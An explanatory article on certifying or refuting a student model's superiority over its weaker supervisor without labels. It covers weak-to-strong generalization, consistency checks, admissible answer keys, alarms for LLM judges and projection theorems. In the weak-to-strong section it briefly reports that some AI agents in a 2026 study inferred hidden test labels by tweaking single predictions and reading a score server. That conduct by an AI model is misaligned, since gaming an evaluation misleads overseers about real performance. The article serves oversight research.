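# Refuting and certifying a student model's superiority over its supervisor without labels

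## What a comparison without labels has to establish

Developers usually measure how often an AI model is wrong by comparing its answers with labels, which are correct answers known independently of the model. Nobody has labels for some questions, such as forecasts for the next decade or whether a very long program is safe. The lack of labels matters most when a model, the *student*, may be more capable than its *supervisor*, the model or person that supplies its training signal or checks its work. The supervisor's answers can then no longer stand in for the correct ones.

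Suppose a student and its supervisor have each answered the same 100 yes/no questions, and nobody has the *answer key*, the complete list of correct answers. An observer compares their answers and finds that they match on 80 questions and differ on 20, a *disagreement rate* of 20%. The observer wants to know each side's *error rate*, the share of its answers that are wrong, and above all which error rate is lower. *Superiority* means that the student's error rate is lower than the supervisor's on a stated set of questions (here, the 100) or on a stated distribution of such questions.

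The two sheets do not settle the matter. Here are two answer keys, both of which fit them:

| | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 75 |
| Only the student right | 15 | 5 |
| Only the supervisor right | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Student's error rate | 10% | 20% |
| Supervisor's error rate | 20% | 10% |

The two answer keys differ on ten of the disputed questions and give opposite rankings of the student and supervisor. The observer sees the same 80 matches and 20 mismatches under either key.

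### Weak-to-strong generalization

The terms student and supervisor come from research on a problem in training language models. Developers steer these models largely by rewarding the behaviour that human evaluators rate highly, which works as long as the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when they cannot, for instance when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. Since no suitable superhuman model was available, they built an analogy in which a small model took the place of the human supervisor.

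They trained the small model on correct labels and had it answer fresh questions. Next they trained a much larger model on those answers, mistakes included. For comparison they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered (PGR), places the student between its supervisor and that ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

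With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 70% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. When a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% with an added training term that rewarded confidence in its own predictions. PGR was lower on other tasks. It was close to zero on chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors, and usually around 10% on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Burns and colleagues' explanation for the gains is that a large model has already learned much of what a task requires before it trains on the supervisor's answers, so even weak answers can draw out knowledge the supervisor lacks.

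All three accuracies in the formula require labels. Burns and colleagues used labels for scientific purposes, but noted that they will be missing for tasks on which humans cannot evaluate a superhuman model. Their experiments therefore show that a student can outperform its supervisor, but not how a supervisor without labels could tell that it has. Labels can also improve training. Students often got better for a while and then worse, as they began to copy their supervisors' mistakes. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy against the labels peaked added 15 percentage points to the PGR compared with training to the end. The team called this cheating because a real supervisor could not do it.

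Later work has raised the scores but still depends on labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that the AI company Anthropic released in April 2026, used nine AI agents to search for better training methods. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days of tuning known methods; the agents reached 0.97 in five. Labels for the test questions sat on a remote server that returned only a score, but some of the agents worked out a hidden label by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose or fell. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, Anthropic explained that it had chosen a task with a verifiable outcome because it needed an automatic and reliable way to grade progress. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes students that come close to the ceiling in general knowledge, mathematics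 and chess with the help of a filter, trained on a small labelled set, that predicts which of the supervisor's answers are reliable.

### Wrong somewhere, no better, better

People who argue about whether to trust a student over its supervisor often slide between three claims:

- The student is wrong somewhere.
- The student is no better than the supervisor.
- The student is better than the supervisor.

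One bad item proves that the student is wrong somewhere. In the running example, the student has 10 errors under Key A, where it is better than its supervisor, and 20 under Key B, where it is worse. Since it has errors under both keys, finding one does not help to choose between the keys.

"The student is better" and "the student is no better" are claims about averages, and each is the exact denial of the other, so refuting one proves the other. Either way, the evidence has to bear on both models' error rates, and inspecting the student alone covers only one. For example, a list of twelve student errors has no bearing on the ranking if the supervisor gave the same twelve wrong answers.

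Proof that the student made few enough errors would still establish its superiority. If the student answered all 100 questions correctly, the supervisor must be wrong on all 20 disagreements. More generally, the two make the same errors on the 80 matching answers, and exactly one of them is wrong on each disputed yes/no question. If the student is wrong on *d* of the 20, the supervisor is wrong on the other 20 − *d*, so the student makes fewer errors whenever *d* is below ten. Proving that the student made fewer than ten errors across all 100 questions would therefore establish that it is better than the supervisor. Finding one student error rules out a perfect score, but the student could still be more accurate than the supervisor.

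### Popper's asymmetry and its limits

Proving that a model has made an error differs from proving that it has made none, much as refuting a general law differs from proving one. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can prove it, because the law covers every swan there has been or will be. The philosopher Karl Popper (1959) built an account of scientific method on this asymmetry in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. In his account, scientists deduce predictions from a theory and test them. A failed prediction counts against the theory, while a successful one supports it only provisionally, since a later test may still overthrow it. Popper called a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated" to avoid calling it true or even probable.

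"The student is never wrong" has the same logical form as the law about swans, at least when it covers an open-ended supply of questions, and one error refutes it. No single question can refute "The student is better on average," because a better student may fail on any particular question, and no single question can prove it either. With an answer key, anyone could settle this second claim either way by counting errors on the 100 questions. Its logical form has no asymmetry, so any asymmetry in a comparison without labels has to come from the evidence, which may be able to reveal mistakes but not confirm correct answers.

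A second difference is what the tester can observe. Popper's scientist can look at the swan, but the observer of the two answer sheets can't directly see whether the student's answer to question 37 is wrong, because that is the information a label would supply. The observer needs some substitute for direct observation before refuting anything.

Popper himself tried to define what it means for one false theory to be closer to the truth than another, since Newton's physics, for example, is false but still far better than its predecessors. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts, he proposed that the better theory has more true consequences and no additional false ones, or fewer false ones and no loss of true ones. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that no false theory can meet this condition. Suppose a false theory gains a true consequence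 that its rival lacks. Joining that truth to any falsehood the theory already implies produces a false consequence that the rival also lacks, so the theory cannot gain truths without gaining falsehoods.

Student and supervisor are easier to compare than two false theories. They have answered the same finite list of questions, each answer is right or wrong, and their error rates rank them even if both are badly flawed. Error rates therefore define which of the two is closer to the truth, a definition Popper failed to find for theories, and only the labels needed to apply it are missing.

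### Consistency checks

Rules that connect one question with another can partly replace the missing labels. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses rules under which inputs related in a certain way must have correct answers related in a corresponding way, whatever those answers are. A *consistency check* tests whether a model's answers obey such a rule. A *violation* is a set of answers that fails the check, so at least one of them must be wrong.

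In one of their examples, a forecasting model gives one probability that women will make up more than half of the US Senate in 2035 and another that they will make up half or less. Suppose it gives 0.3 and 0.8. Nobody knows the right probabilities today, but they must sum to 1, and the model's sum to 1.1. The errors in the two forecasts therefore total at least 0.1, though either forecast or both could be wrong.

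Popper warned that no disproof is conclusive in practice, because a defender can always dispute the observation. A similar problem arises here when the second question is not the exact negation of the first. If the first asks about "more than half" and the second about "fewer than half" instead of "half or less", neither covers an even split, and the model's two probabilities may add up to less than one without any mistake by the model. Fluri and colleagues therefore preferred rules that hold without exception, accepting that stricter rules would catch fewer errors.

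A consistency violation by the student does not establish that it is worse than its supervisor. Suppose two yes/no questions are exact negations of each other, so the right answer is yes to one and no to the other. A student that answers yes to both has made exactly one error. A supervisor that answers yes to one and no to the other passes the check, but it is either right twice or wrong twice. The student may therefore have made one more error than the supervisor or one fewer, and the check cannot distinguish these cases. Fluri and colleagues found violations even in chess engines that play far better than any human.

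Passing these checks is no more conclusive. If every yes and no on a perfect answer sheet were swapped, the result would still pass every check on negations, with an error rate of 100%. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) contains a similar case for probabilities. On questions with three possible answers, a system that assigns one third to each answer and two thirds to its negation satisfies every check in the study but provides no information about the question. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti explains why this happens. In the version given by Andrews and Sarkar (2026) in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a finite set of stated probabilities is consistent exactly when no combination of bets at those odds would guarantee a profit, or equivalently, when some probability distribution fits them all. That distribution need not resemble the true one, as in their example of a forecaster who is certain that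 all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

Comparing two answer sheets is a check of this kind, based on the rule that a question has only one correct answer. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, shows that if two experts disagree anywhere on a test without a key, they cannot both have a perfect score, while full agreement excludes no score. The 20 mismatches in the running example therefore show that at least one sheet has errors, but not which one. An earlier study, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), applies the same logic to groups of models. Its alarm proves that something has failed when it goes off, but models that behave alike never set it off, even if they are all wrong.

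An exposed error can count in the student's favor. Where the two answer sheets differ on a yes/no question, proving the supervisor wrong also proves the student right. A clean record may also be evidence of accuracy, given an assumption about how likely the test was to catch a mistake. At most, such evidence could yield a *certificate* that the student is superior, either under every *admissible key* or with a stated probability. An admissible key is an answer key that breaks no known logical rule and contradicts no verified fact. Most evidence will fall short of a certificate but may still be useful. What can evidence that only exposes errors contribute to trusting a student more than its supervisor?

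## What agreement and contradiction can prove about two sets of answers

Evidence exposes errors by ruling out possible answer keys. Without any rules or verified facts, any of the 2<sup>100</sup> keys to 100 yes/no questions could be the true one. A rule such as "question 8 is the negation of question 7" removes every key that gives both questions the same answer. A proof that the answer to question 12 is no removes every key that answers it yes. The remaining keys are admissible, and an observer can prove a claim about the two answer sheets only if it holds under all of them.

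### The admissible-key test

Write $K$ for the set of admissible keys, $s$ for the student's answers and $w$ for those of the weaker supervisor. Let $e(s,k)$ be the number of questions on which the student's answers differ from key $k$, which is the student's number of errors if $k$ is the true key. Each of the three claims that people confuse then has its own condition:

| Claim | What proves it |
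|---|---|
| The student is wrong somewhere | $s$ is not in $K$ |
| The student is better than the supervisor | $e(s,k) < e(w,k)$ for every $k$ in $K$ |
| The student is no better than the supervisor | $e(s,k) \geq e(w,k)$ for every $k$ in $K$ |

If the student's own answers form an admissible key, they may all be correct, so nobody can prove that the student made an error. Otherwise, the student has at least one error under every admissible key. The conditions for "better" and "no better" can both fail, as with Keys A and B in the running example, and then we can't determine whether the student is better than its supervisor.

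Every added rule or fact shrinks $K$, so it can only make more claims provable. A false rule may remove the true key and lead the observer to certify a student that is actually worse than its supervisor. Dropping a doubtful rule is safe because it can remove a certificate but cannot create a false one.

Philosophers call this kind of comparison dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes arguments that a set of beliefs is irrational because some alternative would have greater "epistemic utility" however the world turned out. Here the admissible keys correspond to the ways the world could turn out, and utility is the number of correct answers. Daoust (2020) describes dominance arguments as a recent attempt to show why consistency matters even though consistent beliefs can be entirely false.

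For yes/no answers, such arguments do not always succeed. On two questions that are exact negations of each other, answering yes to both guarantees one error, while answering yes and no produces none or two. No set of answers therefore beats yes/yes under both admissible keys, even though yes/yes is certainly wrong somewhere. (Probabilities scored by squared error behave differently: an inconsistent pair always has a consistent replacement that scores better under every key.)

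### The supervisor has to be caught first

If the supervisor's answers break no rule and contradict no verified fact, they are themselves an admissible answer key. They could be the true key, in which case the supervisor has made no errors and no student can have made fewer. Certifying any student as better, however capable it is, therefore requires evidence that the supervisor is wrong somewhere.

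The same argument works in the other direction. If the student's answers are admissible and differ from the supervisor's, one admissible key gives the student a perfect score and the supervisor at least one error. Nobody can then refute the student's superiority. For a student and supervisor who differ on at least one question, there are four cases:

| | Supervisor's answers admissible | Supervisor's answers inadmissible |
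|---|---|---|
| **Student's answers admissible** | The ranking stays open | The student may be certifiable; its superiority is irrefutable |
| **Student's answers inadmissible** | No certificate is possible; the student's superiority may be refutable | Either may be possible |

The 100-question example with 20 disagreements falls in the top left cell, because no rule links its questions and nobody has verified any answer. More questions of the same sort would not help.

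A certificate that the student is better requires catching the supervisor in a contradiction, but a contradiction alone is not enough. Suppose two questions are negations of each other, and the supervisor answers yes to both while the student answers yes to one and no to the other. The supervisor has certainly contradicted itself, but either one could still be more accurate. With 20 disputed yes/no questions, a certificate requires the student to be right on at least 11 under every admissible answer key. The most direct way to show this is to settle the disputes one at a time.

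*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) considers the related problem of choosing a supervisor for training. For students that learn by a linear method under squared error, it concludes that unlabelled data cannot determine how useful a weak supervisor is to a student. That usefulness depends on how the supervisor's errors interact with the way the student learns.

### Three rival answers to one question

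Some contradictions are enough for a certificate. Suppose three historians date a manuscript to 1310, 1340 and 1370. At most one of them is right, and perhaps none is. A supervisor and a student each judge the three dates separately, marking each as correct or incorrect. Three yes/no judgments have eight conceivable keys, but the rule "at most one date is right" leaves only four. The table gives the number of errors under each:

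| True date | Supervisor marks all three correct | Supervisor marks 1310 and 1340 correct | Student marks none correct | Student marks 1310 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1310 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1340 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1370 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Since at most one of the three dates can be correct, a supervisor that marks all three correct makes at least two errors, while a student that marks none correct makes at most one. The student is therefore better under every admissible key, which certifies its superiority without labels.

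The student needs no knowledge of manuscripts to earn this certificate, since a program that prints "incorrect" for every question would earn it too. All the evidence comes from the supervisor's contradiction, which guarantees that at least two of its approvals are false. The certificate also covers only these three judgments, so it gives no reason to trust the student's judgment of a fourth date or another manuscript.

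A student that picks one date does worse on this test. If it marks only 1310 correct and the true date is 1340, it makes two errors, approving 1310 and rejecting 1340. The supervisor that approved everything also makes two. Since a tie is possible, the observer cannot certify this student, even though the student's date may be right. In this example, a student can get a certificate more easily by rejecting everything than by giving a useful answer.

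The supervisor must also approve at least three mutually exclusive answers before a student that rejects everything is certain to beat it. If the supervisor marks only 1310 and 1340 correct, the student is never worse, but it ties when one of those dates is right. In general, if the supervisor approves $m$ answers of which at most one can be right, it makes $m-2$ more errors than the student when one of them is right, and $m$ more when none is.

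With $m=2$, a modest further fact would be enough. If someone proves that neither 1310 nor 1340 is right, only the first and last rows of the table remain, and the student leads by two errors in both. Having many such questions also helps. Suppose the supervisor approves two rival answers to each of 50 questions and the student rejects them all. The student is ahead unless every question has a right answer among the two approved, in which case the totals tie. An observer who can put an upper bound on the probability of a tie can certify the student's lead with a stated probability.

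All of these results count missing a right answer and approving a wrong one as equally bad. Philosophers who apply accuracy arguments to yes/no beliefs disagree about how to weigh such errors, and Siscoe's survey of their work shows that different judgments about the value of belief lead to different requirements of rationality. In the manuscript example, if missing the right date is more than twice as bad as approving a wrong one, the supervisor that approved everything does better whenever one of the dates is right. The certificate therefore shows only that the student has a lower error rate, and the student could still be less useful.

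### Error floors, and rules that can never certify

The rule "at most one is right" treats yes and no differently, since it allows three noes but forbids three yeses. Many common consistency checks treat yes and no alike, and those checks can never rank two models.

Five paraphrases of one yes/no question have the same correct answer, so there are only two possible answer keys, all yes and all no. A model that answers yes four times and no once has one error under the first key and four under the second. A model that answers all five the same way has either no errors or five. In general, a model that answers yes $a$ times and no $b$ times to paraphrases of one question has either $a$ or $b$ errors, so it has at least $\min(a, b)$ errors whatever the correct answer is.

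The floor is the proven minimum number of errors, so a model with a lower floor has not necessarily made fewer errors. Five answers that split 3–2 have a floor of two, while five unanimous answers have a floor of zero. But if the unanimous answers are wrong, they contain five errors, while the split contains only two or three.

Each answer is right under exactly one of the two keys, so any model's errors under the two keys add up to five. If a student made fewer errors than its supervisor under both keys, its total would be less than five, which is impossible. So the student's and supervisor's answers to these five questions can never certify that the student is better.

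This argument extends beyond paraphrases. Suppose that swapping every yes and no in an admissible key produces another admissible key. On $n$ questions, each model's errors under a key and its swapped version add up to $n$, so a student with fewer errors than its supervisor under one key has more under the other. No student can therefore have fewer errors under every admissible key, no matter how often the supervisor contradicts itself. Rules about paraphrases and exact negations have this property, so a test built only from them cannot certify superiority, however many questions it includes. The observer also needs something that breaks the symmetry, such as a verified answer or a rule that limits how many answers can be yes.

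Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, derives error floors for probabilities too. They apply to miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities a system states and how often the events happen. Suppose a system gives an event a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.8 too, on average over many cases. Neither number alone would prove miscalibration without labels. But the two true frequencies must add up to 1, while the stated probabilities add up to 1.6, so the system's gaps average at least 0.3 over the two questions, whatever the labels are.

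Kato also proves that nobody can attribute the floor for a set of questions to any one answer without an assumption about the others. In the example, the first 0.8 may be right and the second too high by 0.6, or the other way round. A floor of zero means only "not refuted", and the floor can rise without the error rising.

Kato computed such floors for four prediction systems on two sets of texts. One of the eight combinations did not pass the pilot stage, and the other seven gave positive floors between 0.029 and 0.194. Each floor was between half and nine tenths of the same error as estimated with labels. Because this fraction varied, the floors alone would not be a safe basis for ranking the systems. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) applies the same reasoning to two forecasters of one outcome and derives the smallest calibration error that their joint reports imply.

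### What the disagreement rate limits

Disagreement between student and supervisor gives a different kind of bound. Suppose they differ on 12 of 100 yes/no questions. If the student is wrong on $d$ of the 12 and the supervisor on the rest, the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's is $12-2d$ percentage points. This gap can range from −12, if the student is wrong in every dispute, to +12, if it is always right.

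The disagreement rate therefore limits how much better the student can be, and equally how much worse, without any indication of which it is. If $D$ is the number of questions on which they differ, then under every key $k$

$$|e(s,k)-e(w,k)| \;\leq\; D \;\leq\; e(s,k)+e(w,k)$$

The left side holds because only disputed questions can contribute to a difference in errors. The right side holds because at least one model is wrong in every dispute. Both sides hold for any number of possible answers. With more than two, the models may both be wrong in the same dispute, which narrows the gap between their errors.

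The left side shows how much the choice between the two can matter. If a student agrees with its supervisor on 99% of questions, their accuracies differ by at most one point, and checking which is better may not be worth the effort. A student that is ten points more accurate must contradict its supervisor on at least 10% of questions. Training a student to agree with its supervisor on every question therefore rules out improvement as well as deterioration.

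The right side of the inequality gives a lower bound on the two models' combined errors, and researchers have long used disagreement to estimate error. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) proposed in *Co-Validation* that comparing two independently trained models' answers on unlabelled data could validate or invalidate the models. If two copies of a neural network have the same error rate, the inequality allows their disagreement rate to be anywhere from zero to twice that rate. Jiang and Baek (2022) reported in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* that when copies differ only in the random seed used in training, their disagreement rate is very close to their error rate. This helps to estimate how often such copies are wrong, but not to rank a student and a supervisor, which are different models and may share many errors or few.

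### A logic of unsupervised evaluation

Corrada-Emmanuel has turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure, which he calls a logic of unsupervised evaluation. It lists every score a test-taker could have, then rules out those that the test-taker's answers make impossible. It uses only counts of answers, not the content of the questions.

Suppose a test-taker sorts ten items into types *a* and *b*. A possible evaluation consists of three numbers: how many items are truly *a*, how many of those the test-taker identified, and how many of the *b* items they identified. Before anyone sees the answers, there are 286 possible evaluations. If the test-taker answered *a* four times and *b* six times, they cannot have identified more than four *a* items or more than six *b* items, which leaves 210 possible evaluations.

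A linear equation then does most of the work. Every true *a* item received either a correct *a* or a mistaken *b*, so

$$\text{true } a \text{ items} = \text{correct } a \text{ answers} + (6 - \text{correct } b \text{ answers})$$

The equation excludes, for example, an evaluation with seven true *a* items, three correct *a* answers and one correct *b* answer. If only one *b* answer is correct, the other five were given to true *a* items. Adding the three correct *a* answers makes eight true *a* items, not seven. Only 35 evaluations satisfy the equation, one for each combination of zero to four correct *a* answers and zero to six correct *b* answers.

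A single test-taker could still have any score from zero to ten, so one set of answers can't reveal a failure. A second test-taker adds a constraint because the same answer key applies to both. The observer sets a requirement, such as "more than half right on each type", and checks whether both test-takers could meet it for each possible number of true *a* items. If no number lets both meet it, at least one of them has failed, and an alarm goes off.

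*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* applied this to three language models that graded 281 arithmetic answers by another model, PaLM 2. The requirement was that each grader recognise more than half of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. Mistral Large marked 27 answers wrong, GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 wrong, and Claude Haiku marked 146.

Mistral Large marked only 27 answers wrong, so it could meet the requirement only if fewer than 54 were truly wrong. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 answers right, so it could meet the requirement only if fewer than 94 were truly right, and therefore at least 188 were wrong. These conditions cannot both be true, so at least one grader failed. The labels show that both did, since Mistral Large recognised 26 of the 237 wrong answers and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of the 44 right ones.

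Comparing Mistral Large with Claude Haiku did not set off an alarm, even though Mistral Large had missed 89% of the wrong answers. Both models could have met the requirement if there had been, for example, 40 wrong answers.

The alarm tests whether both graders can meet a fixed standard. It cannot rank them, as the admissible-key test shows. The procedure assumes no rules linking one question to another, so every complete set of answers is an admissible key, including each grader's own. If one grader's answers are the key, that grader is perfect and the alarm must be due to the other's errors.

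One more fact about the answer key can turn the same counts into a certificate. Suppose whoever assembled the test discloses that at least 178 of the 281 answers were wrong, without identifying them. Mistral Large marked 27 wrong, so it missed at least 151. If exactly 178 were wrong, GPT-4 Turbo made at most 150 errors. In that worst case, all 47 answers it marked right were wrong, and 103 of those it marked wrong were right. GPT-4 Turbo is therefore better by at least one error, and this guaranteed lead grows if more than 178 answers were wrong. The disclosed total rules out Mistral Large's answers as the correct key, as any certificate must. Scored against the labels, Mistral Large made 212 errors and GPT-4 Turbo made 49.

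A strong assumption about errors can replace most of this information. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* shows that if three graders err independently, the pattern of their votes fits only two evaluations. One is correct, and the other treats every right judgment as wrong and every wrong one as right, which reverses the ranking by accuracy. Knowing whether more than half of the graded answers are wrong is enough to choose between them. The formulas for these evaluations can sometimes return irrational numbers, which shows that the assumption is false, because any share of a finite test is rational. Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so independence needs separate evidence.

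### Alarms for AI judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the replies of others, which raises the question of who checks the judge. Corrada-Emmanuel applied his alarm to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges look at two chatbot replies and choose reply *a*, reply *b* or a tie. The two judges were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators:

| Verdict | Creators | GPT-4 | Key from other human experts |
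|---|---|---|---|
| Reply *a* | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Reply *b* | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Tie | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The alarm uses only the two judges' columns. The key's totals for the three verdicts must add up to 25, which allows 351 combinations, and the procedure checks each one. If eight comparisons were truly ties, for instance, GPT-4 could have identified at most three of them, because it called only three ties.

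Corrada-Emmanuel reports that an alarm goes off if the judges are required to be more than about 46% accurate on every verdict. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), a shorter account of the same example, gives the requirement as 50%. The judges' totals do not support either figure. Suppose the answer key contains six *a*'s, 15 *b*'s and four ties. The creators could then have correctly identified five *a*'s, ten *b*'s and all four ties, and GPT-4 four *a*'s, all 15 *b*'s and three ties, so both judges would be at least two-thirds accurate on every verdict. The joint counts of their verdicts, comparison by comparison, also allow this key.

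Two-thirds is the highest standard that both could meet. For GPT-4 to exceed it on *a*'s and ties, the key could contain at most five *a*'s and four ties. For the creators to exceed it on *b*'s, the key could contain at most 14 *b*'s. Those limits total 23, but there are 25 comparisons, so any requirement above two-thirds sets off the alarm.

The corrected threshold makes the alarm much less sensitive. GPT-4 identified about 14% of the ties in the human experts' key, and the creators identified 25% of the *a*'s. Both figures are far below 50%, but an alarm set at 50% does not go off, because the judges would have met that threshold under some other possible key.

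The alarm can show that a judge failed, but not which one. At a requirement of 70%, at least one judge must have failed, and the counts show that it could be either. If the creators' verdicts are all correct, GPT-4 identified at most three of ten ties. If GPT-4's verdicts are all correct, the creators identified at most ten of 18 *b*'s.

Checking the verdicts on each comparison can expose failures that don't show in the totals. Corrada-Emmanuel gives the example of two judges who each choose *a* ten times and a tie ten times, but disagree on all 20 comparisons. Their identical totals set off no alarm. But at most one judge can be right on each comparison, so they cannot both be right more than half the time.

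An alarm may also mean that the test has no correct key. There may be no single right answer to which of two chatbot replies is better, and the human experts in MT-Bench agree only about 80% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that anyone who builds an answer key from such experts should report the highest accuracy that their disagreements allow them all to have. The disagreement inequality implies that two experts who differ on 20% of questions cannot both be more than 90% accurate, whatever the true key is.

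## Theorems that certify an improvement under an assumption about the truth

Rules about paraphrases and negations can never rank two sets of yes/no answers, but they can certify an improvement in probabilities. Correcting a contradictory pair of yes/no answers means reversing one of them, which may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Contradictory probabilities can be adjusted without fully reversing either one, and a geometric argument gives the direction of the adjustment and the minimum improvement guaranteed.

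### Moving to the nearest point of a convex set

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A filled disc is convex and a ring is not. Take a point *w* outside a convex set and let *s* be the point of the set nearest to it, which mathematicians call the projection of *w* onto the set. Then *s* is closer than *w* to every point *f* of the set, however far away *f* is:

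$$|w-f|^2 \;\geq\; |s-f|^2 + |w-s|^2$$

The inequality holds because the lines from *s* to *w* and from *s* to *f* meet at an angle of at least 90°. If the angle were smaller, a short step from *s* towards *f* would stay inside the set and come closer to *w*, so *s* would not be the nearest point. At exactly 90°, the two sides are equal by Pythagoras's theorem, and at a wider angle the inequality is strict because *w* is further from *f*.

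Someone who knows only that the truth lies in a convex set can improve any guess outside the set by moving it to the nearest point in the set. The squared error falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which can be measured without knowing the truth. Logic guarantees that the truth is in the set for probability forecasts, but this is an assumption for a student trained by a weaker supervisor.

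### Repairing a contradictory forecast

Suppose a supervisor gives a probability of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. The true pair will turn out to be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the consistent forecasts are the pairs on the line between those two points. The nearest of them to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4). The total squared errors are:

| | Supervisor: 0.7 and 0.5 | Repaired: 0.6 and 0.4 |
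|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| It does not rain | 0.74 | 0.72 |

If the two probabilities add up to 1 + *v*, subtracting *v*/2 from each reduces the total squared error by *v*²/2. Here *v* is 0.2, so the repair reduces the error by 0.02, whatever the weather turns out to be.

This is a case of a theorem by de Finetti. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane recount in *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), he proved that a set of forecasts passes his betting test for consistency exactly when no rival set is sure to have a lower squared error by some fixed margin.

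*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extends the result from squared error to all continuous *proper* scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score only when they state the probability they believe. Under any such scoring rule, for every inconsistent forecast, some consistent forecast scores better in every possible outcome. No other forecast does at least as well as a consistent one in every outcome. This agrees with the admissible-key test, in which no student is certain to beat a supervisor that breaks no rule.

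The proof uses the projection argument. Each admissible key is a list of ones and zeros, and a forecast is consistent exactly when it is a weighted average of such keys. The consistent forecasts therefore form a convex set that contains every admissible key, including the true one. Each proper scoring rule has its own measure of distance, called a Bregman divergence. The distance from *a* to *b* may differ from the distance from *b* to *a*, but the divergence still satisfies the projection inequality.

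The gain can exceed the guaranteed minimum. In an example adapted from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives a tennis player a 0.95 chance of winning a tournament but only a 0.55 chance of reaching the final. The nearest consistent forecast is 0.75 for both. Switching to it reduces the squared error by 0.08 if she wins the tournament or doesn't reach the final, and by 0.48 if she loses the final.

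The certificate depends on how errors are scored. The weather repair does not reduce the total absolute error, which is 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it does not, both before and after the repair. For any pair of probabilities, the totals for the two outcomes add up to 2, so no pair can have a lower total than another under both outcomes. Absolute error is not a proper score, because a forecaster who believes 0.6 can lower their expected absolute error from 0.48 to 0.47 by announcing 0.65.

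A lower squared error also does not guarantee a lower error rate. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.9 for rain and 0.8 for no rain, and an observer reads anything above 0.5 as a yes. The observer reads both as yes, so exactly one answer is wrong. The repair changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, so the second answer becomes a no. There are then no errors if it rains and two if it doesn't.

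The certificate also covers only this repair of the supervisor's forecast and a few forecasts very close to it. A student that gives 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain is consistent, but if it rains, its squared error is 1.62 against the supervisor's 0.34. A consistent student beats the supervisor's 0.7 and 0.5 in both outcomes only if it puts the chance of rain between about 0.588 and 0.608. A student that knows much more about the weather would usually give a forecast outside that range. The supervisor could also make the repair itself, as forecasters do when they remove arbitrage from their own probabilities.

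### Weak-to-strong training as a projection

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) applies the same geometry to a student trained on a supervisor's answers. The student predicts numbers, such as how soluble a molecule is. Its internal representation of the input stays fixed, and training adjusts only the final layer to bring the student's outputs as close as possible to the supervisor's. The functions that a linear final layer can produce form a convex set, because the average of two linear functions is linear. The trained student is the function in that set nearest to the supervisor's, which is the supervisor's projection onto the set.

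Write *f* for the true answers, *w* for the supervisor's, *s* for the trained student's and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all questions. If *f* is in the student's set of functions, then

$$\mathbb{E}(s-f)^2 \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}(w-f)^2 - \mathbb{E}(s-w)^2$$

The last term is the *misfit*, the average squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the supervisor's. The theorem guarantees that the student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which requires no labels to measure.

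The proof takes a small step of size *t* from the student towards the truth. Convexity keeps $s+t(f-s)$ within the student's set, so it cannot be closer than *s* to the supervisor:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(s-w+t(f-s)\big)^2 \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}(s-w)^2$$

Expanding the left side, dividing by *t* and letting *t* shrink to zero leaves $\mathbb{E}[(s-w)(f-s)]\geq 0$. The supervisor's error expands to

$$\mathbb{E}(w-f)^2 = \mathbb{E}(s-f)^2+\mathbb{E}(s-w)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}[(s-w)(f-s)]$$

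and since the last term is not negative, the theorem follows.

The theorem assumes that the loss is squared error, the set of possible students is convex, the true function is in that set (*realizability*), and training finds the best fit over all questions, not just a sample. It assumes nothing about the supervisor, which could be very poor.

For example, suppose water runs into a tank at a steady rate, and its true depth after one, two and three hours is 1, 3 and 5 cm. The supervisor reports 1, 6 and 5. A student that can only produce straight lines fits these reports with 2, 4 and 6. The supervisor's average squared error is 3, the student's is 1 and the misfit is 2, so the student gains exactly the misfit. (By error rate the supervisor is still ahead, since it is wrong once and the student three times.)

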